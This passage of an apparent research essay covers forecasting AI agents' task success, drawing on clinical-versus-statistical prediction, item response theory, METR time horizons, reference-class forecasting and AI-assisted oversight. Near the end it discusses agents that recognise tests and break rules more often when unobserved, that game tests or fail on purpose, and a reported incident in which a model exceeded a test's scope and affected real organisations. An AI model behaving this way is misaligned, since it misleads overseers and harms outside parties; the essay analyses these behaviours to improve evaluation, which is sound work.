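R is the best formula's correlation with the outcome. G measures how closely the expert's usual weights match that formula, and S measures how consistently the expert applies them. C measures whether the expert's departures from those weights reflect useful knowledge missing from the formula.

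Suppose R is 0.6, G is 0.8, S is 0.7 and C is 0. The best formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome. For a copy of the expert, meaning a formula that uses the expert's usual weights, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For the expert, it is 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.34. In this example, the expert loses more accuracy through inconsistency than through poor weights, and the copy beats the expert because it applies the same weights every time. The expert would need a C of about 0.25 to match the copy, but Kuncel and colleagues report that C is usually zero or very small.

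Statisticians can also fit a formula's weights to every recorded outcome, while experts often see a biased selection. Admissions officers never see how the students they rejected would have done, and the students they admit may do well partly because the programme is good. Experts can even cause the outcome they expect. Dawes's example is a waiter who expects a poor tip, gives the table less attention and therefore gets a poor tip.

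Developers who rely on their impression of an agent have the same problem. If they give it only tasks that look easy, they won't find out whether it could have done the others. Better feedback should help, as it did in the experiments where people learned to make less extreme predictions after seeing many outcomes.

### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that a person should sometimes overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data. Anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and the effect on tonight's plans is obvious. An interviewer's feeling that an applicant lacks drive is much weaker grounds for overruling a formula, because a lack of drive is hard to check and may have little effect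 on job performance.

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right, and an expert reverses 100 of them. If the expert picks those 100 no better than at random, about 80 right predictions become wrong and about 20 wrong ones become right. The number of right predictions falls from 800 to about 740. To break even, the expert has to find cases where the formula is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate.

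Most experts don't seem able to recognise when an algorithm is wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so they used methods that allow for this. They report that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some people can recognise cases that it gets wrong.

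*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired worse employees on average. This result concerns each manager's hires as a group, so some individual exceptions may still have been good decisions.

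People may overrule formulas too often because a formula's mistakes are easy to notice. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician was known to do better. The hospital should have compared the formula's errors with the clinicians' errors.

### A formula for agents

The simplest version of item response theory, also called the Rasch model, provides a natural formula for agents:

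P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If an agent's ability is 1.5 and a task's difficulty is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance of success is 73%. On a task with a difficulty of 2.5, the difference is −1 and the chance is 27%. In the version that Ge and colleagues use, the agent's ability of 1.5 might be the sum of 1.2 for the language model and 0.3 for the scaffold.

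A computer can estimate these numbers from a table of which agents solved which tasks, but a new task has no results, so Ge and colleagues predict its difficulty from 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the task, its tests and a correct solution, then gives 12 of the ratings, such as how complex the fix is. GPT-5.4 explores the code and gives the other three. A ridge regression then combines the ratings, using weights learned from tasks whose difficulty is known. It penalises large weights to keep them from fitting chance patterns.

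Like the doctors in Einhorn's study, the language model describes the case, and a formula combines the descriptions. The table shows the AUROCs on tasks left out of the regression's training data. In the first column, the prediction for every task is the agent's average pass rate. The last column comes from a model fitted to all the results, including those it predicts, so it is an upper limit for this kind of formula and not a real forecast.

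| Benchmark | Agent's average | Ratings and formula | Fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |

The ratings closed about half the gap between the first column and the last on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third on the other benchmarks. These scores are much better than those of models that forecast their own success, but the task is easier because each score pools many agents, so a forecaster gets credit for knowing that one agent is stronger than another. That knowledge alone produces the 0.718 in the first row, though the same forecast would have an AUROC of 0.5 for a single agent.

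The formula also relied on a correct solution, which a forecaster normally doesn't have before an agent starts work. When Ge and colleagues used ratings based only on the problem statement, the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified fell to 0.786, still clearly above the agent's average.

Predicting results on a new benchmark was harder. After training on three benchmarks, the best version scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for predictions based only on each language model's average. Ge and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as a rough starting point and refining them once some agents have tried the tasks.

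Other agents' results predict an agent's success better than ratings do. For new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, predicting success from only the share of other agents that had solved each task gave an AUROC of 0.852. Adding the known abilities of the new agent's model and scaffold raised this to 0.930. Other models' average behaviour also predicted a model's exam results well.

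The formula can also shorten the testing of a new agent. Ge and colleagues could estimate an agent's ability before it had attempted any tasks, with an average error of 0.79, which is about as accurate as testing it on ten random tasks. An error of that size can turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 31% or 69%. Ge and colleagues then chose the most informative tasks for testing the agent, those where the chance of success is nearest 50%. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer mattered much.

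All of this assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent, so the formula can't represent an agent that is unusually good at databases and unusually bad at graphics. It also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which may stop being true as companies train models to work with particular scaffolds.

### Forecasts from human time and past trends

How long a task takes a skilled person is another guide to its difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. The method fits an S-shaped curve of the same kind as in item response theory, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty:

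P(success) = σ(s × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time))

Here s is how much the log odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. Suppose the horizon is one hour and s is 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the agent's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. On a four-hour task, it is 23%. Someone who knows only how long a task would take a person can therefore forecast an agent's success without judging how hard the task looks. Ge and colleagues cite work showing that difficulty estimated from agents' results rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person.

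The formula gives the same forecast for all tasks of equal length, though some hour-long tasks suit agents much better than others. It also needs a reliable estimate of how long the task takes a human, and a person who guesses that time by reading the task may reintroduce the errors the formula was meant to avoid.

To forecast agents that don't exist yet, researchers have to extend a trend. METR reported in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon in the example would reach four hours after 14 months, and the chance of completing the four-hour task would rise from 23% to 50%. This forecast also assumes that progress continues at the same speed.

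*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows how such a forecast can go wrong. After comparing six methods on older results from 38 models, Apollo chose to predict models' Chatbot Arena ratings from their release dates, and their benchmark scores from those ratings. In February 2025, it predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a basic scaffold and 87% with a highly optimised one.

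The best published scores at the start of 2026 were a little above 80%. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the same model solved about 74% with a minimal scaffold on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Apollo Research's forecast was therefore about 6 points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for basic scaffolds. It had predicted a 33-point gap between the two, but the actual gap was about 7 points.

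Apollo Research had warned of one likely cause. Almost all its data came from models that had improved mainly through more initial training, before developers began training models heavily to reason and to work as agents. That later training may have taught models to do much of what an elaborate scaffold used to do. This change is a possible broken leg, because a language model or a person who knew about it could have adjusted the forecast. But some of the forecasters thought their estimates were too low, and raising both estimates would have made the more accurate one worse.

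### Does the comparison with clinicians hold?

Language models differ from clinicians in ways that could reduce a formula's advantage. Fatigue and mood don't affect them, and averaging several forecasts of the same case removes much of their random variation. But a language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still be inconsistent in the lens model's sense, by giving a fact more weight in one case than in another without good reason. Researchers could check for this by fitting a formula to a language model's forecasts and testing whether the formula predicts outcomes better than the language model does.

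A language model can also make a statistical prediction by fitting a regression to an agent's record and reporting the result. If it then raises the estimate because the task looks easy, it is overruling the formula. Like a bail judge who overrules a formula, it has to be right about the exceptions often enough to improve on the formula's predictions.

Formulas don't always beat language models either. Some language models did better than curve fitters on training runs. A formula that leaves out important facts, or assumes the wrong shape for a curve, can be less accurate than an informal forecast.

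The errors may differ too. The studies of people mostly measured correlation, which doesn't measure overconfidence, the most consistent error in models' forecasts about agents. Unlike equal weights, a regression corrects overconfidence, because it also estimates a starting level from past results. If the ratings are useless, the regression forecasts the average pass rate for every task, and that forecast beat the models' own on the TBLite tasks.

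For agents, much of a formula's benefit may therefore come from including the pass rate, and a language model given the pass rate might predict just as well. The overconfident forecasters mostly didn't have it, so we can't tell from their results whether language models combine the right information poorly when they have it.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give a language model and a formula the same information, including the agent's past results and a set of ratings for each task. The model would estimate the probability of success by judgment, and the formula would calculate it using weights learned only from earlier tasks. Both would predict whether the agent will succeed on new tasks, without seeing a correct solution. The researchers would run each agent several times per task to estimate how much of the outcome is chance. They would calculate the AUROC and Brier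 score separately for each agent, so that neither method could score well merely by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones.

The test would have to be fairly large. Even with 500 tasks, five times as many as Kaddour and colleagues used, the AUROC for one agent would be uncertain by about 0.05 in each direction, too much to detect a small advantage.

Existing studies have examined formulas and models' own forecasts separately. Ge and colleagues used Claude's ratings in a formula but did not compare the result with Claude's own probability of success. Kaddour and colleagues asked models for probabilities but gave them no track record and did not fit a competing formula to the tasks. Ge and colleagues already have the ratings and results, so the missing comparison would only require showing them to a language model and asking for a forecast.

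The researchers could then show the model the formula's forecast and let it adjust the number. If the changes improved the Brier score on new tasks, the model would have found some real broken legs. In Kaddour and colleagues' qutebrowser task, the setting that the agent couldn't look up may have been a broken leg, since general ratings of difficulty could easily miss it. Even so, the forecaster that noticed the problem gave the agent a 45% chance of success, higher than the overall pass rate of any of the three agents in the study.

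## Choosing a reference class for an agent

A formula for predicting success needs past results, and a forecaster usually has several sets to choose from for an agent. Its developers may know how often it succeeds overall, how often it succeeds at one kind of task, and how often its previous version succeeded. These pass rates can differ by 30 percentage points or more, so a forecaster who starts from a base rate has to choose which one to use. Planners of railways and roads have dealt with a similar choice for two decades, with fairly good results, but the choice is harder for agents because they change so quickly.

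### The inside view and the outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. When the members wrote down how long the project would take, their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

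The expert made both forecasts from knowledge he already had. His first came from the inside view, reasoning from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the obstacles they can foresee. His second came from the outside view, finding similar cases and counting how they turned out. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that the inside view makes forecasts too optimistic because it ties them to plans and scenarios.

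*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why forecasts based on plans tend to be too optimistic. Builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten go well is about 60%. An agent's task is also a series of steps, so a forecaster that imagines a sensible route to the solution can overestimate the chance of success in the same way, although an agent can sometimes notice a failed step and try again.

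Details about a case also reduce uncertainty less than people expect. Kahneman and Tversky point out that if predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, the likely range for a single case is 92% as wide as the range for its whole class.

### The planning fallacy

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it among 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5, and only 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days.

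Yet the forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times. The students who expected to take longer usually did, so the forecasts ranked them well even though they were about three weeks too early. A forecaster of agents can show the same combination of good discrimination and poor calibration.

In a later experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74% of their thoughts were about the future, mostly plans for doing the work, and 7% were about past experience. Buehler and colleagues then tried to make students use their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. Others did this too, then worked out when they would finish this one if they followed their usual pattern and described how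 that could happen.

| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did little to reduce the students' optimism unless they also applied it to the new assignment. Applying it removed the optimism, but the errors stayed the same size because forecasts were now too late about as often as they were too early. A similar instruction might help the models in the coding-contract experiment, which kept forecasting too high even with their failures in the prompt. If it worked as it did for the students, it would reduce the models' overconfidence without helping them tell which contracts they could win.

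People who predicted someone else's finishing time did not show the planning fallacy. They relied more on the other person's past and tended to predict a date that was too late.

### Reference-class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky suggested a five-step procedure for using the outside view without throwing away an expert's knowledge. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates the range of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, judges how well such intuitions predict, and moves the estimate towards the class average, further if they predict poorly. The last step applies the correction formula for impressions described earlier.

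Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. Suppose the publisher, given two manuscripts, is right 80% of the time about which will sell more. Kahneman and Tversky take 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 as a rough measure of validity, which gives a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. They had not tested the procedure systematically and presented it only as a suggestion.

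Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method for large construction projects, called reference-class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Find a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Use this distribution to find the most likely outcome for the new project.

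The UK adopted the method for transport projects. In 2004, guidance for the Department for Transport set out how much planners should add to their cost estimates. For a railway estimated at £100 million, they would budget £140 million to have an even chance of staying within the budget, or £157 million to have an 80% chance. For a road with the same estimate, the figures would be £115 million and £132 million. The percentage added depends only on the type of project and how much risk the government accepts.

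*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that costs exceeded estimates by an average of 5% in 39 British transport projects approved after the change, compared with 38% in an earlier study of 50 public projects. Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had used another method. In the UK, 62% of projects stayed within budgets meant to give them a 50% chance of doing so. In the US, 53% stayed within budgets meant to give them a 70% chance.

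These comparisons are imperfect because the earlier British study covered other kinds of public project as well as transport, and Park's data leave out cancelled projects and cost increases before the design was complete. Adding money to every budget also reduces the average overrun even if forecasts of individual projects don't improve. The later British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 points. As with Buehler's students, the evidence that the outside view removes bias is stronger than the evidence that it makes individual forecasts accurate.

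The method can also change the behaviour it is meant to correct. Park lists the objections that planners may submit lower estimates if they know officials will raise them, and that people may spend a generous budget because the money is available.

In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results, with exceptions. In a study of Turkish public buildings, the method gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but other statistical methods did better once there was a detailed design. In a study of 57 hydropower projects, it would have prevented some bad investments but also blocked some good ones, with no overall improvement in economic results. Any correction that treats every member of a class alike carries this risk.

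Some critics argue that large projects run over budget because they are complex and uncertain, not because planners are systematically biased. Either way, raising a cost estimate based on past overruns corrects the average error, provided that whatever caused those overruns still affects the new project.

### One task, many classes

The first step of Flyvbjerg's method raises an old philosophical problem, known as the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who understood probabilities as frequencies, observed that a single event belongs to many classes and that the frequency can differ between them. He recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

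Suppose an agent is about to attempt a database task. The figures in this table are invented. The last column shows the range of true pass rates that fit the results if chance is the only source of error.

| Reference class | Successes | Pass rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent, all tasks | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |
| This agent, database tasks | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| All agents, this task | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26–55% |
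| Previous version, database tasks | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35–65% |

Each pass rate is right for its own class. Under Reichenbach's rule, this agent's database tasks are a better reference class than all its tasks, if ten results are enough to count as reliable. But the rule doesn't settle whether to use this agent's database tasks or all agents' attempts at this task, because neither class contains the other. The two classes overlap only in this agent's attempts at this task, and it hasn't made any. We can't calculate the pass rate for that overlap from the pass rates of the two classes without further assumptions.

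Reichenbach's answer was to collect more cases where the classes overlap. A developer may be able to do this by running an agent ten times on the same task, which is impossible with a project like a railway. That solves the problem if the developer can afford the runs and check the results.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem also affects people who don't think of probabilities as frequencies. In his view, a probability is always conditional on something, so "the probability that this agent will succeed" is incomplete until someone states what it is conditional on. We then don't need to ask which of the four numbers is the true probability. Hájek conceded that we still have to decide which one to rely on in practice.

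That question is easier to answer when there are many forecasts. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem over a large number of predictions, although they can't solve it for an individual case. A developer with results from several hundred new tasks could forecast them all using each reference class in turn and see which class gives the lowest Brier score, though that class might still be a poor one for the next database task.

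### Combining classes instead of choosing

A broad reference class misleads because it includes cases that differ from the one at hand, but narrowing it leaves few cases, which is also misleading. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, others on the same subject, or all hardcover novels. Engineers face the same choice. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching projects on more properties made the forecasts more accurate, but also less reliable, because fewer projects matched.

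Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks overall, and its true pass rates on different types of task have a standard deviation of about 15 points around that figure. A forecaster who uses 60% for database tasks will typically be off by about 15 points. A forecaster who uses the agent's pass rate on ten database tasks will typically be off by the same amount, because of chance. With only three database tasks, the chance error would be about 27 points, so the broad class of all tasks would give a better forecast. The narrow class of database tasks would be better with 40 results, because the chance error would fall to about 7 points.

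Partial pooling uses both classes and lets the number of cases set the weights:

estimate = w × narrow rate + (1 − w) × broad rate, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class. The constant k depends on how much the types of task differ, and is roughly p(1 − p)/s² − 1, where p is the broad pass rate and s is the standard deviation of pass rates between types. For the invented agent, k is 0.24/0.0225 − 1, or about 10. With ten database tasks, w is therefore 0.5 and the estimate is 45%. Adding ten imaginary database tasks with six successes gives the same result, 9 out of 20. The typical error is about 10 percentage points, lower than with either class alone.

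If the types differed by only 5 points, k would be about 95 and the estimate would be 57%, close to the overall rate. If they differed by 30 points, k would be below 2 and the estimate would be 34%. The developer can set the weights by measuring how much the agent's pass rates vary across many types of task beyond what chance would produce, and so doesn't have to decide by intuition how narrow the class should be.

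Other agents' results can improve the starting point. Suppose the 40 attempts at this task came from agents that pass 50% of all tasks on average. The invented agent passes 60%, so its overall odds of success are 1.5 times theirs. The other agents passed this task 40% of the time, which is odds of 0.67. Multiplying by 1.5 gives the invented agent odds of 1, or a 50% chance. This is a rough version of the item response model.

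The agent's 3 out of 10 on database tasks should lower that forecast only if the other agents did clearly better on the same ten tasks. If they also passed about three, the tasks were hard for everyone and the record shows no special weakness. If they passed eight, the agent is probably bad at database work, and the forecast should be well below 50%.

### Forecasting an agent from the records of others

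Language models can combine such records informally, and they do it well when forecasting an average. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and then revise. The experts were five copies of one language model, each playing a different security specialist. For the tests on agents, the researchers used only the first round and averaged the five estimates.

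They used three cybersecurity benchmarks. For Cybench and CyberGym, the panel saw descriptions and overall success rates for all but one agent, and estimated the missing agent's rate. BountyBench has separate rates for finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities, and the panel estimated one missing rate out of 30. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Mean of the other agents |
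|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Lorenz and Fritz also report calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 points for these two models, but those figures aren't comparable with the last column. Calibration error measures the gap between average forecasts and average outcomes in groups of similar forecasts, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a panel forecasts 32% for two agents that score 26% and 38%, its average error is 6 points and its calibration error is 0. The panels' average errors were between a quarter and a half as large as those from using the mean.

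Most of the improvement came from information about which agents were involved. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between forecasts and results was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Forecasts near the average of the other agents would produce a negative correlation, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that average. With full information, the correlation rose to 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym. The models apparently used information about how the named agents compare. Recall of published scores alone doesn't explain the result, because the models' errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when they had to give the scores without the other agents' results.

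The panels' forecasts were less accurate outside the range of their records. On CyberGym, the largest deviation was for an agent that outperformed every agent in the panel's records. This weakness matters because new agents are often stronger than their predecessors.

These forecasts all predicted average success rates, across 40 tasks each on BountyBench and Cybench and 1,507 on CyberGym. Such averages are much easier to forecast than success on single tasks. Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks and a panel forecasts 35%. If the panel used 35% for every task, its Brier score would be 0.2125, barely worse than the 0.21 it would get from using the true 30%, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

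When Lorenz and Fritz scored the forecasts task by task, the two models' Brier scores were about 0.13. Forecasting the same overall rate for every agent and task would have scored 0.16. The panels' knowledge of the agents therefore removed about a fifth of the error, and a better forecast would have needed information about individual tasks.

### When the record may not fit the agent

When an agent is updated, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the previous version's record. The UK government updated its 2004 construction figures in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), but sixteen years is far too long to keep using an agent's record. Partial pooling limits the weight the old record gets. If the pass rates of successive versions typically differ by 15 points on a given type of task, even thousands of runs by the old version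 give a forecaster only about as much information as ten runs by the new one. If new versions usually improve, the forecaster can raise the starting estimate, but a version that is better overall can still be worse at some tasks.

Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the model. On BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of vulnerabilities in the company's own coding tool and 35% in a research scaffold that offered only terminal commands. A forecaster who averaged these into a single pass rate for o3 would be 27.5 points off for both agents. The gap was much smaller for exploiting vulnerabilities, 47.5% against 37.5%, and could be chance with 40 tasks. A scaffold may therefore help with one kind of work and make little difference to another, so no single adjustment will correct a record from an old scaffold.

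The tasks people give an agent may also differ from those it was tested on. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear instructions and results that software can check, while people's own requests are often vague. Suppose an agent passes 80% of clear tasks and 40% of vague ones. Its pass rate is 76% on a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are clear, but 60% in an office where half are. A developer who has recorded results for each kind can correct for this by weighting the two pass rates by the office's proportions instead of the benchmark's. If the benchmark has no vague tasks, the developer can't estimate the pass rate on them by collecting more benchmark results.

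Finally, an agent may be able to tell a test from real work. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and a model that suspects one may act differently. If it does, the pass rate from testing is a base rate for runs in which the agent suspects a test, and such runs may be rare once people are using it.

The choice of reference class matters most when success includes following rules that the agent could break. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, testers will see violations in 2.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it will break the rule in about 9.6% of those. Ten thousand more test runs would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't show how often the agent breaks the rule in real tasks.

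Recognising the test helps an agent less on a difficult programming task, because it still has to write code that works. But it might remember a published solution, or find a way to satisfy the tests without solving the problem, and then its pass rate would be higher than its success rate on real work. An agent could also fail on purpose, which would make its pass rate too low.

Testers could compare the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. This is only a partial check because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and tasks that look like tests may be unusual in other ways. A better source of base rates is a random sample of the agent's real work, with the results checked afterwards. Those runs belong to the right reference class as long as the agent can't tell which of them will be checked.

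## What this means for using AI to oversee AI

Checking a random sample of an agent's real work shows how well it has been doing. But people who oversee agents also have to make decisions before there is any work to check, and they increasingly ask language models to help with those too. A model that checks work reliably may be unreliable at helping with these earlier decisions, because most oversight decisions require predicting what an agent will do.

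### Which decisions are predictions

| Decision | What the overseer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Whether to accept a piece of work | Whether this work is correct |
| Which agent should get a task | Each agent's chance of succeeding at it |
| How much review to pay for | How often the agent's work will be faulty |
| Whether to stop a run | The chance that the run will succeed if it continues |
| Whether to deploy a model | How often it will fail in future work, and how badly |

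Only the decision in the first row requires judging an answer. The others depend on predicting whether an agent will succeed, and a different forecast can change the decision. Suppose a cheap agent costs $1 per run, a strong one costs $4, and an engineer does the task for $20 whenever a run fails. If the cheap agent has a 50% chance of success and the strong one 80%, the expected costs are $11 and $8, so the strong agent is the better choice. On an easier task, where the chances are 95% and 99%, the expected costs are $2.00 and $4.20, so the cheap agent is better.

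Teams usually set a review budget before the agent has written anything. Suppose a review costs $30 and catches 80% of faulty patches, and a faulty patch that gets through costs $500. Reviewing a faulty patch saves $400 on average, so reviews are worth paying for if more than 7.5% of patches are faulty. A team that expects 95% of patches to pass would skip them. If only 35% actually pass, each skipped review saves $30 but loses $260 on average.

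The decision to stop a run works the same way. If success is worth $10 and finishing the run will cost another $2, continuing makes sense when the chance of success is above 20%, whatever the run has already cost.

A model's accuracy as a judge is weak evidence that it can estimate an agent's chance of success. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own answers to maths problems fairly well but did no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right. A developer who had tested only its judging would have missed this. More capable models may tend to be better at both, but a judging score still doesn't measure what the model knows about the agent. Developers therefore need to test forecasts separately, by comparing them with actual outcomes for the agents and tasks they care about.

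### Waiting to judge the result

An overseer can often do without forecasts by letting the agent try, judging the result and throwing away the failures. For example, if an agent has a pass rate of 30%, each run costs $1 and good tests check every patch, a correct patch costs $3.33 on average, and a developer can get one without knowing the pass rate.

The reply is weaker when the judge makes mistakes. The earlier judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the developer uses it on an agent that is right 22% of the time, and reruns the agent until an answer passes, that answer has only a 46% chance of being right. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that chance, which is the same whether the answer passes on the first attempt or the tenth.

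Waiting to judge the result can't prevent harm that the attempt itself causes. Suppose a successful run earns $50, but every run has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, which is more than the run can earn, so nobody should start it. Even a perfect judge could only report the harm afterwards.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Someone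 reading the transcripts could identify those nine runs, but only after the harm. The important decision, whether to allow internet access, depended on predicting what the model would do with it. AISI's standard cyber tests no longer include that access.

### Running the agent first and grading the runs

A developer can often turn a prediction into a judging problem by running the agent many times where failures hurt nobody, such as on a copy of the code with no outside connections, and grading the results. The share that succeed is an estimate of the pass rate. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

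√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of runs. With 20 runs and a pass rate of 30%, this is about 10 percentage points. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 20 runs could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

That may still be accurate enough for a forecast. The last column of this table gives the expected Brier score for using the observed share to forecast the next run. Always forecasting the true rate of 30% would score 0.210, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.250.

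| Runs | Standard error, in points | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.231 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.221 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.212 |

Forecasts based on five runs score no better than a constant forecast of 0.5, but forecasts based on 20 runs score close to the best possible. Differences between agents are harder to measure. If two agents have pass rates of 30% and 40%, the difference between their results over 20 runs each has a standard error of about 15 points, so the worse agent will often score higher.

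If the developer wants the pass rate for a kind of task instead of a single task, the runs should cover many tasks. For the coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each, about two thirds of the variation in outcomes came from differences between tasks. Running that agent once on each of 20 tasks would estimate its overall pass rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Running it five times on each of four tasks would also take 20 runs, but the standard error would be about 17 points.

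The estimate applies to the conditions of the sample, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real work.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a fallible judge grades the runs, the share that pass isn't the pass rate. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction, which for an agent is

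true pass rate = (observed share of passes − F) / (T − F)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it passes 43.2% of an agent's answers. It would pass 30% of them if all were wrong and 90% if all were right. The observed 43.2% is 0.132/0.60 = 22% of the way from 30% to 90%, so an estimated 22% of the agent's answers are right. Treating 43.2% as the share of right answers would make the agent look nearly twice as good.

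The correction removes the bias but increases random error, because it also divides the error in the observed share by 0.6. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 18 points, compared with 9 for a perfect judge, so the developer needs about four times as many runs for the same precision. The estimate can also be negative. If the judge passes 5 of 20 answers, the formula gives −8%, and the developer can conclude only that the pass rate is probably low.

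A mistake about F, the share of the agent's wrong answers that the judge passes, also changes the estimate a lot. If F is 35%, the agent's true pass rate is 15%, and if F is 25%, the true pass rate is 28%. Li's comparisons of coding agents showed that developers can't safely reuse the judge's error rates from an earlier version of the agent.

Measuring the judge's error rates on the new agent takes a lot of human checking. To estimate F with a standard error of 5 points, people would have to check about 84 wrong answers, which an agent with a pass rate of 22% gives in about 108 attempts. But once people have checked a random 108 attempts, the share that are right estimates the pass rate with a standard error of 4 points and needs no correction. By the formula of Dorner and colleagues, adding an unlimited number of this judge's verdicts would make those 108 checked answers as informative as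 about 144 checked answers alone. So the correction is most useful when someone already has good reason to believe that the judge's error rates carry over to the new agent.

### Rare failures

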